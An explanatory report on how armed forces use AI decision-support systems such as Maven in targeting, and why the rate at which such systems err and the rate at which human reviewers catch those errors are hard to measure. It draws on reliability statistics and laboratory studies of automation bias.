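# Trust in automated military decisions and the measurement of their risks

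## What militaries delegate to AI and what it means to leave the risk unmeasured

Armed forces use artificial intelligence to propose targets, summarise intelligence and compare plans of attack. Most of this software consists of decision-support systems, which analyse data and make recommendations that a person accepts or rejects. That person remains formally responsible for the decision. The safety of this arrangement depends on how often the software is wrong and how often the person notices, but armed forces have published little about either.

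Several armies use such systems in combat. Israel has used Gospel and Lavender to generate targeting recommendations in Gaza, and Ukraine uses Delta, GisArta and Kropyva to consolidate battlefield data, according to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), a study of how cadets and civilians take advice from algorithms. The best-documented case is the American military's Maven Smart System. Supplied by the US company Palantir, it gathers intelligence on one digital map and helps users find targets and choose weapons. US forces used it heavily in Operation Epic Fury, the air and missile campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026. A second American platform, GenAI.mil, gives military and civilian staff access to commercial chatbots, mainly for office work.

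### One target, from sensor to strike

A missile launcher parked beside a warehouse may leave traces in satellite, drone and radar data and in intercepted communications. In 2024, the Maven installation at US Central Command, the headquarters for the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington. No staff could look through all of that data. For comparison, one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of imagery from the satellite company Maxar.

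So a computer-vision model, a program that has learned to recognise kinds of object in pictures, scans the images first. It puts a yellow box around the launcher and labels it, and an analyst then confirms or corrects the label. This first human check covers only what the model has marked. If the model misses a second launcher, nobody may ever look at it.

Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, showed the next steps in a public demonstration in March 2026. A few mouse clicks turn the launcher into a "detection" and move it into a workflow, as DefenseScoop's *DOD components face 'aggressive' timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026) recounts. The launcher is then one of several possible targets. Commanders can have the system list targets by type, such as radar stations or missile batteries, and rank them by strategic importance, Klare (2026) writes in *AI Plays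 Major Role in the War on Iran*. Once someone picks the launcher, the software proposes aircraft or missiles that could hit it and compares them by distance, fuel and time to strike, and an operator selects one.

The next step is approval. *AI Decision Support Systems*, a policy memo by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, illustrates it with an invented case. The target prepares to move, and an analyst asks for new options that use only the forces already in the area. The system suggests a munition with a larger blast radius and revises its estimate of civilian harm. The officer, the authorising commander and a military lawyer then weigh the chance that the target escapes against the added danger to people nearby. They exercise real judgement, but the software produced the ranking, the options and the estimate of civilian harm.

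After approval, the user can order the strike in the same interface and watch its effects through the same sensors. The system can then process damage reports and produce new target lists. According to Klare, all of this can happen within minutes.

In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people from the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using Maven, matched the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. CSIS concludes that Maven can speed up targeting decisions without a loss of analytical rigour. This may be true, but the comparison is of output, and CSIS gives no error rate for either team.

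Once someone has activated it, an autonomous weapon selects and engages targets without further human action, whereas Maven leaves both choices to a user. The Pentagon's main policy on the subject, Directive 3000.09, reflects this distinction by covering autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons but not decision support. Rosen and Anderson-Samways think the omission rests on the flawed presumption that software which only shapes a decision leaves human judgement intact. They argue that the system has already framed the choice by the time a person enters the process. Kahn and colleagues argue that the concern mostly reflects human error, which critics project onto the software, unless standing procedures tell operators to follow recommendations without thinking. The two positions lead to different remedies, but both require finding out what reviewers do with the recommendations they receive.

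### Trust, reliance and their failures

Trust is an attitude and reliance is a behaviour, and a person's trust in a system may not match how much they rely on it. An intelligence officer may doubt a system's target list and still approve most of it, because headquarters expects several hundred strikes that day and she has no other list. Her colleague may admire the same software but check every entry by hand. A survey of their attitudes would therefore be misleading about how much each of them relies on the software.

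Trust is calibrated when it matches how reliable the system is in the conditions of use. Those conditions matter because AI systems tend to fail in settings that differ from their training data, a limit that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) stresses in its advice to commanders. For example, if a model recognises tanks well in open desert but badly under smoke, an operator with calibrated trust readily accepts its labels on a clear day and asks for a second source when there is smoke.

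Automation bias means relying on automated output more than its accuracy warrants. It produces two kinds of error. In a commission error, the user follows a wrong recommendation. For example, the software labels a water tanker as a missile launcher, and the analyst confirms the label although the picture shows a tanker. In an omission error, the user fails to act because the software raised no alarm. For example, a watch officer sees an unfamiliar track on the radar but lets it pass because the system has not flagged it.

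The opposite failure is algorithm aversion, which means rejecting an algorithm's advice even though it is correct or more reliable than the alternative. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS Vincennes, the American cruiser that shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988. By their account, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, relied on their own mistaken judgement instead. Ordering the crew to trust the system less would not have helped.

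Calibrated trust, automation bias and algorithm aversion are all defined partly by the system's accuracy. If an officer approves 98 of 100 recommendations, an observer cannot tell which of the three her approvals reflect without knowing how many recommendations were correct. Her trust is well calibrated if 98 were correct and she rejected the other two, but if only 80 were correct, she approved at least 18 errors.

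### What can go uncounted

Exposure here means the expected harm from all the decisions in which people rely on a system. It depends on the error rate (the share of the system's recommendations that are wrong) and the catch rate (the share of those wrong recommendations that reviewers stop before anyone acts on them). It also grows with the number of decisions, so a better system can create more exposure if it is used more widely. Exposure is unmeasured when nobody can estimate it because decisions, errors or catches were not counted.

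Decisions are often hard to count. For a single strike, the software may have contributed a detection, a ranking, a choice of weapon and an estimate of civilian harm, each of which somebody accepted. The number of users and the volume of text a model processes are poor measures of how many such decisions were made. A proper count would record each recommendation and what the reviewer did with it, including recommendations that led to no strike.

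Errors are harder to count, because someone has to establish the truth independently of the system. After a strike, the evidence may lie under rubble in enemy territory. Outsiders tend to hear of a wrong target when the harm is too great to overlook, as when a missile hit a school in the Iranian town of Minab on the first day of the war. The statistics may count a strike on an empty shed that the software had labelled a depot as a success, and they omit launchers that the model never marked.

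Errors that reviewers catch are the easiest to overlook, because stopping an error prevents the event that would have drawn attention to it. Even a careful log of rejections is not enough to calculate the catch rate, which is the share of wrong recommendations that reviewers reject. Suppose reviewers reject 5 out of 100 recommendations. If those five were the only wrong ones, the catch rate is 100 per cent. If 20 were wrong, including those five, it is 25 per cent. If all five were correct, the reviewers caught no errors and showed algorithm aversion instead. Only an independent check of both the accepted and the rejected recommendations can distinguish these cases.

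### The scale of use in 2026

On 9 March 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg directed that Maven become a programme of record, a formal acquisition programme in the Pentagon's budget, by the end of September. In a letter that Reuters reviewed, he said he wanted to make AI-enabled decision-making "the cornerstone of our strategy" (*Pentagon to adopt Palantir AI as core US military system*, Free Malaysia Today, 2026). All US combatant commands, the headquarters that direct operations, were already using the system, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). NATO's version reached full operational capability on 22 June, Rozouvan reports in *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO*.

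The number of Maven users rose fivefold in sixteen months. CSIS cites a figure of more than 20,000 for May 2025. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary of defense, put the number at about 50,000 in January 2026 and over 100,000 that September. The war accounts for part of the increase. During the campaign, use on classified networks rose by 89 per cent from one month to the next, a Pentagon spokesperson said in Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI*.

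On 8 April the White House counted more than 13,000 targets struck in Iran in the first 38 days, a figure that Klare cites. The share that Maven supported is much less certain. Stanley repeated the total at a conference in May and said the operation had used Maven for strike missions "across the entire battle space", but he gave no proportion. He was more specific in sworn testimony quoted in Arab News' *Elon Musk’s AI tool Grok was used in strikes against Iran*, stating that Maven "enabled" US forces to deploy over 2,000 munitions against 2,000 distinct targets within 96 hours. Those targets are about 15 per cent of the White House total, which can serve only as a minimum because the testimony covers four of the 38 days. The testimony also calls for some caution because the government presented it in a lawsuit against xAI, the maker of the Grok model, and Stanley used it to praise what Grok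 had done for Maven.

*America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary in Foreign Policy In Focus, gives a far higher share, attributing "almost all" of 13,500 strikes to Maven. It links this claim to the Reuters story on Feinberg's letter, but that story, published in March when the war was three weeks old, mentions thousands of strikes and gives no share. The higher figure may turn out to be true, but so far it has no traceable source.

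Officials also have not defined what "support" means. Maven may have found a target or only displayed one that analysts had found by other means. A former senior defence official told DefenseScoop that people who watched Stanley's demonstration had wrongly concluded that AI was running the war. The degree of human oversight of the AI functions in Iran "remains unclear", according to *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, an analysis from the British defence institute RUSI.

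GenAI.mil has spread even faster. The Pentagon launched it with Google's Gemini on 9 December 2025 (CDAO, *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform*, 2025) and later added ChatGPT and Grok. The platform passed one million unique users within two months, according to the War Department's *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership*. By September 2026, Mazol said, 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had used it, and about half a million used it nearly every day. He estimated that about 80,000 people in the department had used generative AI before the current administration. *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’* (Harper, 2026) also quotes him on his plan to extend the most advanced models to secret and top-secret networks.

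In the same week, another senior official cited more than two million users in a single week, according to Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*. A weekly count cannot exceed the number of people who have ever used the platform, so either Mazol's figure was out of date or the two officials counted different things. Neither figure measures reliance, because someone who has a chatbot tidy up a memo and someone who passes on its summary of an intelligence report each count as one user.

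Officials have said far less about mistakes. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance in the war when Al-Monitor (2026) examined it that spring. Stanley has said that his office tests its algorithms diligently and that people and machines checking each other can "drastically reduce the errors", but Breaking Defense's account of his remarks gives no error rate for either people or machines. Feinberg's letter promises "rigorous testing and evaluation standards" as a benefit of the new status, but the system had already entered combat before it received that status. Training has had to catch up too. In the U.S. Army's *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system*, the official who leads the training plan said that "Maven's use is being fielded so fast" that the Army needed to deliver instruction as quickly as possible.

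The Pentagon may have classified counts of Maven's errors. It cites operational security when it refuses to discuss the system, which moves targets through a single workflow and could in principle log every acceptance and rejection. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), former officials said that the systems had largely worked as programmed but that the people behind them may be unable to keep up. They gave no numbers, but reviewers who cannot keep up also catch fewer errors. The number of Maven users grew fivefold in sixteen months, and it is unclear whether knowledge of how often the system errs, and how often its users notice, has grown nearly as fast.

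## How exposure can grow while a system improves

Suppose a decision-support system makes N recommendations in some period, with an error rate e and a catch rate c. Reviewers can expect N × e wrong recommendations, and a share of 1 − c gets past them. The expected number of uncaught errors is therefore

N × e × (1 − c).

Suppose a headquarters makes 1,000 decisions with a system that is wrong 5 per cent of the time. Its reviewers face 50 wrong recommendations, and if they catch 90 per cent, five reach the people who act on them. The supplier then cuts the error rate to 2 per cent, so the headquarters uses the system for 10,000 decisions. Reviewers now face 200 wrong recommendations. If they catch only half, 100 get through, twenty times as many as before the system improved.

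The factor of twenty is the product of ten times as many decisions, an error rate 0.4 times its old value, and a fivefold rise in the share of errors that reviewers miss, from 10 to 50 per cent. Even if reviewers still caught 90 per cent of errors, 20 would get through, four times as many as before. An official could then truthfully say that each decision had become safer, since the risk per decision would have fallen from 0.5 to 0.2 per cent. Reviewers would have to catch 97.5 per cent of errors to keep the number that get through at five.

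This example uses invented numbers to show that exposure can grow while a system improves. Showing that this has happened in a real army would require the real values of N, e and c. The assumed fall in the catch rate is plausible because more recommendations leave less time to check each one, and laboratory studies have found that people tend to watch automation less closely when it is reliable. Greater exposure also does not prove that the headquarters chose badly, since staff working by hand might have made more than 100 errors in the same 10,000 decisions. This argument is weaker if most of the decisions are about targets that nobody would otherwise have considered.

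Errors also differ in the harm they do. Multiplying the formula by s, the average harm from an uncaught error, turns a count of errors into exposure:

N × e × (1 − c) × s.

The average must be taken over the errors that get through, which may be worse than the errors as a whole. Suppose that of 100 wrong recommendations, 90 would waste a missile on an empty shed and ten would hit an inhabited house. Reviewers catch 80 of the shed errors and none of the house errors. Their catch rate is 80 per cent, but half of the 20 errors they miss would hit houses. An analyst who assumed that only one in ten of the missed errors would hit a house would expect two such strikes instead of ten. Doing the calculation separately for each kind of error and adding the results is safer. Omission errors need their own calculation, because a launcher that the software never marked is not among its N recommendations.

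### What a clean record proves

Suppose independent checkers examine 300 recommendations and find no errors. If the true error rate were 1 per cent, the chance of this result would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5 per cent. Statisticians therefore have 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below 1 per cent, meaning that a system with a higher error rate would pass this check less than one time in twenty.

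The same reasoning works for any number of clean cases, n. Setting (1 − e)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for e gives roughly 3/n, so statisticians call it the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the formula for series of more than 30 patients to surgeons, some of whom were claiming that nobody had died in their series of keyhole operations.

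Under this rule, 300 clean cases cannot exclude an error rate of 1 per cent. In a large military campaign with 13,000 decisions, about one for each target in the White House's count for Iran, that rate would mean 130 errors. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean cases.

The 130 errors are an upper limit, and the true number could be zero. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining several such limits compounds the pessimism. Multiplying the worst plausible error rate by the worst plausible share of missed errors would have this effect. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that it is better to be "candid than conservative" and to use whatever else one knows about the risk. That is good advice where such knowledge exists.

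*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) shows that if all we know about a program is that it has run for some time without failing, the chance that it will run for as long again without failing is 50:50. More generally, after a time t₀ without failure, the chance of running for a further time t without failure is t₀/(t₀ + t). The formula concerns running time, but the arithmetic is nearly the same for separate cases. After 300 cases without an error, the chance of getting through another 13,000 without one is about 2 per cent.

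The amount of evidence needed depends on how many errors are tolerable. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that public deliberation has not settled that limit for AI, and that AI companies are filling the gap with weaker standards of their own. They want military AI to meet the thresholds of established safety engineering, such as the safety integrity levels, which grade a protective function by how often it fails when needed. The rule of three gives the number of failure-free cases needed as evidence that a system meets each level.

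| Safety integrity level | Failure rate must be below | Clean cases needed if every error comes to light | Clean cases needed if one error in ten comes to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 30 | 300 |
| 2 | 1% | 300 | 3,000 |
| 3 | 0.1% | 3,000 | 30,000 |
| 4 | 0.01% | 30,000 | 300,000 |

Engineers normally apply such levels to devices like a reactor's emergency shut-down system, so the comparison with target recommendations is loose, but it gives a sense of scale.

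### Errors that nobody discovers

The last column of the table is probably closer to military conditions. A record is clean when nobody has found an error, and in war many errors stay hidden. If only one error in ten is discovered, the chance that a case produces a known error is e × 0.1. By the rule of three, 300 apparently clean cases put this product below 1 per cent, which limits e only to about 10 per cent. That allows up to about 1,300 errors over 13,000 decisions. If nobody knows what share of errors is discovered, the clean record sets no useful limit on e.

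Acting on a recommendation can also destroy the evidence about whether it was right. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes this problem for a safety monitor that makes a self-driving car brake. If the car brakes and nothing happens, the braking may have been unnecessary or it may have prevented a crash. Assessors have to reconstruct from the data what would have happened otherwise, and the accuracy of that reconstruction depends on their model. A military strike raises a similar difficulty, because the rubble may not show whether the recommendation to strike was right.

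More computing power does not remove this difficulty. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a look back at their earlier work, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) note that fast computers have made very long simulated tests practical. Doubt then shifts to other matters, such as whether the test's method of separating right answers from wrong ones is reliable. An army could quickly run a vision model over 30,000 archived images, but it would still need to know what each one actually showed.

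### The limits of testing for rare failures

Aviation engineers ran into these limits decades ago, because critical aircraft systems are usually required to have less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. At NASA, Butler and Finelli (1993) calculated how much testing it would take to demonstrate similar reliability in software, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They assumed that software fails with the same small probability on every input. For it to fail on no more than one in a billion ten-hour flights, its average time to failure must be about ten billion hours. Testing one copy would take 1.1 million years, on average, to produce a failure, and testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years.

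Finding and fixing faults does not shorten the wait enough. Butler and Finelli used data from an experiment in which a program's failure probability per input fell from 98 per cent after the first repair to 0.08 per cent after the sixth. Extending the trend, they estimated that programmers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the required level, and that the last of these would take about 340,000 years to appear.

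Redundancy may also prevent fewer software failures than people hoped. In one approach, three teams write the same program separately, and the system uses the majority answer. If each version fails once in a million runs and the failures are independent, two will fail together about three times in a trillion. But Butler and Finelli recount an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, and the versions failed together much more often than independence would predict. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are hard for everybody.

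This matters for human review because the reviewer also gives a second opinion on the same input. Smoke that misleads a vision model may well mislead the analyst who checks its label. An analyst who labels 95 per cent of ordinary images correctly may catch far fewer than 95 per cent of the model's mistakes, because those mistakes are concentrated among difficult images. The catch rate in the formula must be measured on errors the system actually makes.

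Littlewood and Strigini reached much the same conclusion as Butler and Finelli by asking how test results should change an observer's prior belief. Someone who wants even odds that a system will run for a million hours without failure, but can test it for only a thousand, essentially has to believe before testing that it will run that long. They also note that military systems often have lower safety requirements than similar civilian ones. Protection against the enemy requires sophisticated technology, which conflicts with the simple, conservative design needed to protect against the system's own faults.

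Ordinary error rates can still be measured. If independent checkers found ten errors in 300 recommendations, the true rate would probably lie between 1.6 and 6 per cent, which is precise enough to be useful. Rare and severe errors are harder to measure, such as a strike on a crowded school, where even one in 10,000 may be far too many. Littlewood and Strigini say in their later article that what testers can show about such errors depends on the system, the evidence and the available funds. They object to readers who had credited them with a fixed numerical limit.

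### Using what is known beforehand

Later work tries to reduce testing by using other evidence. Self-driving cars have been the usual example since *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, concluded that test drives alone could not demonstrate the cars' safety before release. By RAND's method, a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it was as safe as human drivers. This is the rule of three again, applied to a human rate of about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

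Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, replied with a method called conservative Bayesian inference. Bayesian inference starts from a prior belief and updates it with data, but few assessors can justify a complete prior, which gives a probability for every possible failure rate. The conservative version needs only a partial statement, such as 90 per cent confidence that the car meets its design goal. It then uses whichever complete prior fits that statement and gives the least confidence in the car's safety.

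In one example, the goal is a car a hundred times safer than a human driver. An assessor who starts out 90 per cent confident that the car meets this goal needs 69 million miles without a death to conclude, with 95 per cent confidence, that it is at least as safe as a human. An assessor who starts out 10 per cent confident needs 476 million. The same formula applies to a targeting aid whose error rate must be below 1 per cent and whose makers aimed for 0.01 per cent. Starting with 90 per cent confidence lowers the requirement from 300 error-free cases to about 75, while starting with 10 per cent raises it to about 520.

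So prior evidence can save a lot of testing if the belief based on it is well founded. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this belief could rest on simple safety mechanisms that engineers can verify by conventional means, such as one that stops the car. It is hard to think of an equivalent for a model that labels launchers. The main safeguard there is the human reviewer, and it is uncertain how reliably reviewers catch errors. The method can also require much more testing than RAND's once failures occur. In one case with 43 deaths, it requires 79 billion miles, while RAND's method requires 5 billion.

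### When cases are linked or conditions change

All these calculations assume that the cases are independent and that conditions stay the same. Three hundred images of one stretch of desert, taken on one cloudless afternoon, are not independent, because a model that can handle the first can probably handle the rest. Together they may contain little more information than a dozen images from different days and places.

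When cases are linked, a longer clean record can even reduce confidence. Salako and Muhammad calculated how sure a very sceptical assessor, with some doubt that the cases were independent, could be that a failure rate was below 1 per cent. Confidence rose with the first clean cases but eventually fell towards zero, because a long spell of easy conditions came to explain the record better than good software did. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, had already found that testing is futile for an assessor who starts with too little confidence. These are worst-case results, and a less suspicious assessor would often still gain some confidence. But they show that adding more cases of the same kind is a poor substitute for testing varied ones.

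A move to a new theatre breaks the assumption of unchanged conditions. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, asked how much an old record still counts after such a move. In their example, a self-driving car goes from winter to summer, and an assessor is 90 per cent confident that summer is no more dangerous. At that level of confidence, a thousand clean cases from winter count for only as much as about 120 from summer. An army that moves from desert to city would find it difficult to defend 90 per cent confidence that the new setting is no harder.

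The amount of further testing needed depends heavily on the amount of doubt. In a similar calculation by Zhao and colleagues, a car has driven 69 million miles without a death in one city and moves to another. If the assessor is certain that the second city is no worse, the car needs no further test miles. With 99 per cent confidence it needs 19 million, and with 80 per cent it needs 170 million, more than twice the distance driven in the first city.

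Zhao and colleagues treat a software update like a new city, because a retrained model may fail in different situations. Littlewood and Strigini point out that even a repair can introduce a new fault, and that the harm from a bad repair has no obvious upper limit. They see no way to become confident in a repair except to run the software for a long time afterwards. A supplier who updates a targeting model every few weeks may never leave it unchanged long enough to collect 30,000 clean cases.

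An enemy who uses deception causes the most trouble, because the cases are then no longer a random sample. Littlewood and Strigini note that software tends to fail on particular, non-obvious combinations of inputs, and an enemy has every reason to look for them. Suppose a model errs on 1 per cent of test images, and the enemy finds a way to park and cover lorries so that the model always labels them as launchers. If he sets out 200 such lorries, the model will be wrong about all 200. The earlier record set no limit on this error, since nothing like it had come up in the tests. Reusing old evidence depends on the belief that new conditions are no worse than old ones, which is hard to justify when an enemy is trying to make them worse.

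One practical response is to expand a system's use only as fast as the evidence grows. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) describes this idea for airliners, whose test flights can never cover the lifetime of a whole fleet. Certifiers at first need confidence only in the first six months or so, when few aircraft are flying. If those months pass without failure, that record justifies flying a larger fleet for the next six months, and the process repeats. An army could expand its use of a decision-support system in the same way if it checked the recommendations at each stage. The steps would have to be small, because by Littlewood and Strigini's formula, a headquarters that makes five times as many further decisions as its error-free record covers has a one-in-six chance of making them all without an error.

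## What laboratory studies show about people who monitor automation

In a laboratory, unlike in war, the experimenter plants the errors and can count how many of them people notice. Psychologists have run such experiments since the early 1990s, mostly with aviation in mind. They usually find that people with an automated aid overlook problems that people without one would notice.

### Two early experiments

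*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) examined how a machine's steady level of reliability affects the person monitoring it. Forty people completed four half-hour sessions of a flight simulation on a PC. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic routine looked for malfunctions in the aircraft's systems, and they were supposed to notice any malfunction the routine missed. For some people the routine detected a constant share of malfunctions, either low or high, and for others the share alternated between low and high every ten minutes.

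Parasuraman and colleagues found that after about 20 minutes, people monitoring an automated routine with constant reliability detected far fewer of its failures than people monitoring one whose reliability changed. They called this complacency. Their result does not quite show that good automation makes people careless, because some of the constant routines were consistently unreliable. A later review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, comes closer. It reported that people made significantly more errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied.

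*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, compared people who had an aid with people who had none. Eighty students used a joystick to keep a moving circle on target while watching a map and four gauges for 100 events that required them to press a button. Half had an aid that announced events and recommended a response, but it stayed silent on six events and gave a wrong directive on six others. The researchers had told these students that the aid could be wrong and that the map and gauges, which were on the same screen, were always right.

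| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses to the 88 events that the aid handled correctly | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Events missed, of the six on which the aid was silent | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong directives followed, out of six | 3.92 | Not applicable |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The students with the aid therefore made many omission errors on events that students without it almost never missed. They also followed about two-thirds of the six wrong directives, a catch rate of 35 per cent. Only one student resisted all six directives, and 23 per cent followed every one.

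Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), which attributes the experiment to Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, says the gap should "set off alarm bells" about cockpit design. But the students with the aid did better overall, because its help with ordinary events outweighed the harm from the twelve it got wrong. That trade-off is good in a simulation where every mistake loses one point, but it may be bad if one of the twelve mistakes is a strike on an inhabited house.

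On average, the students thought about 82 per cent of the aid's directives were correct, when the true figure was 94 per cent. A survey of their trust would have made them look sceptical, yet they obeyed most of the wrong directives. Still, students who thought the aid gave more wrong directives made fewer errors, and those who felt it relieved them of responsibility made more.

### How errors get past the person watching

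One explanation is that people shift their attention to other work. Someone with three tasks, one of them automated, will look mostly at the other two. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) give the example of Tesla's then president, who wrote after testing the company's Autopilot in 2016 that he had driven past his exits because he was absorbed in emails and calls. Parasuraman and colleagues' results support this explanation, since people whose only task was to monitor the system detected its failures very well, however reliable it was.

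However, Skitka's students did not steer significantly better with the aid, although they should have if they had simply turned their attention to steering. Lyell and Coiera also found automation bias in people with a single task, such as reading scans for cancer. Divided attention probably makes the problem worse, but it cannot be the whole cause.

People also let the aid's answer replace the search for evidence. Checking takes effort, and most checks only confirm what the aid indicated, so people check less. In a flight-simulator study by Mosier and colleagues, an electronic checklist advised pilots with an engine fire to shut down the engine that was not burning. Three-quarters did, compared with a quarter of those using a traditional checklist. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) uses this example to introduce a distinction between weak and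 strong bias.

In weak automation bias, the user does not look at readily available evidence. For instance, an analyst confirms the label "launcher" without opening a second image that shows a water tanker. In strong bias, she opens the image, sees a tanker and approves the label anyway, because she assumes the model is more likely to be right than she is. Jovchevski and colleagues compare the weak form to negligence. They find the strong form more troubling, because the user gives up a judgement she had a duty to make herself. Requiring her to open the second image would help only with the weak form.

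Skitka's experiment cannot separate the two, because it recorded which buttons the students pressed but not which gauges they had read. A military log that holds only approvals and rejections would have the same gap. The philosophical definition is also narrower than what an army needs to measure. Jovchevski and colleagues count an error as bias only if contrary evidence was available, and they exclude errors caused by an unreasonable workload. An analyst with ten seconds per target may not be biased under this definition, but her mistakes still count towards exposure.

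### Why rare errors are easier to miss

As a system improves, its errors become rarer, and people are bad at finding rare things. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the experiment by Wolfe and colleagues that established it for visual search. People missed 7 per cent of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30 per cent when only 1 per cent of the images did.

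The tendency to miss rare items can be even stronger when the items are very rare. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92 per cent of the targets that appeared more than 1 per cent of the time, but only 27 per cent of those that appeared less than 0.15 per cent of the time.

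The usual explanation for why people miss rare targets is that they require more evidence before reporting one. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, distinguish this threshold from sensitivity, the ability to tell a target from its surroundings. Sensitivity changes little when targets become rare, but people may also stop searching sooner. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, instead attribute the misses mainly to drifting attention, based on an experiment with 60 people.

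Spotting a wrong recommendation is not quite the same as spotting a hidden object, but Wolfe's experiment gives an idea of how rarity might affect the catch rate. In that experiment, 10,000 images would produce 350 misses if half contained a target, and 30 if 1 per cent did. Targets fall by a factor of 50, but misses by a factor of only about 12. If reviewers behaved the same way, making a system more accurate would still reduce uncaught errors, but by much less than its error rate suggests. After a 50-fold drop in errors, exposure would grow only if use increased more than about twelvefold, assuming that the average harm per error stayed the same.

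The effect may also be weaker in a headquarters than in a laboratory. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which people looked for abnormal blood cells. When the researchers told them after each image whether they had been right, both novices and experts became reluctant to report rare cells. Without this feedback, neither group's threshold for reporting them shifted significantly. People who review targets seldom learn whether they were right, so they may be less affected. However, a reviewer who never hears of a mistake may conclude that there are none.

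Where the low-prevalence effect occurs, it is hard to overcome. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that it affects trained radiologists and airport screeners. Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers* suggests that rarity might account for about half of the cancers that screening misses, and that people have little voluntary control over the effect. Telling an analyst that the next error could kill someone may therefore help less than hoped.

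### Skills that fade with disuse

Lisanne Bainbridge described in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) how operators gradually lose the skills they need when automation fails. Designers automate the work they can and leave a person to take over when the system fails, but the automation has removed the daily work that used to keep that person in practice. A more reliable system gives its operator less practice, so she needs more training for the rare occasions when it fails.

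An analyst who has spent three years confirming a model's labels may have read few images without them. When smoke or camouflage makes the model fail, she has to read images unaided and under pressure. Macnamara (2026) raises the same concern about modern AI in *Artificial Intelligence as a Partner in Meta-Analysis*, writing that reliance may weaken people's skills even when they are not using the system, and so make them less able to detect its errors.

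The experiments described above cannot test whether people's skills fade as they use automation. Skitka's student participants used their aid for little more than an hour, far too short a time for a professional skill to decay. The idea is plausible, but studying it would take months or years, with regular tests of how well people work when the system is switched off. If skills do fade, a catch rate measured when a system is introduced will later be too high.

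### Calibrated trust

The best-known account of calibrated trust comes from a 2004 paper by John Lee and Katrina See. According to the summary in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025), Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent will help someone achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they are vulnerable, and say designers should align that trust with what the system can do.

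People can match their trust to a system's average reliability and still miss its errors. An officer who knows that a system is right 94 per cent of the time, and approves all of its recommendations, catches none of them. Lee and See therefore also ask how much a person's trust varies with differences in the system's ability, and whether it is specific to a particular function and moment. An officer whose trust varied in this way might accept the software's vehicle labels but check its estimates of civilian harm.

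Trusting an alarm is different from trusting that silence means there is no problem. *Automation Error Bias, Trust, and Dependence Behaviors* (2026), an experiment in which 68 people monitored simulated drones, builds on earlier evidence that misses and false alarms affect users differently. People who have had many false alarms may begin to ignore warnings, while people whose aid has missed real problems may keep checking for themselves when it is silent. An overall accuracy figure is a poor guide to either behavior because it combines both kinds of error.

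Calibration also depends on feedback. Romeo and Conti report that a system's reliability influences trust more than anything else, and that the first failure can badly damage trust. But people can only respond to failures they know about. If a reviewer misses most of a system's errors and nobody tells her, the system will seem more reliable to her than it is. Skitka's students tended to underestimate the system's reliability, perhaps because the researchers had warned them.

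### Training, experience and explanations

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed this research in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* and concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. They found it in novices and experts, and in individuals and teams. They also found that simple practice did not overcome complacency.

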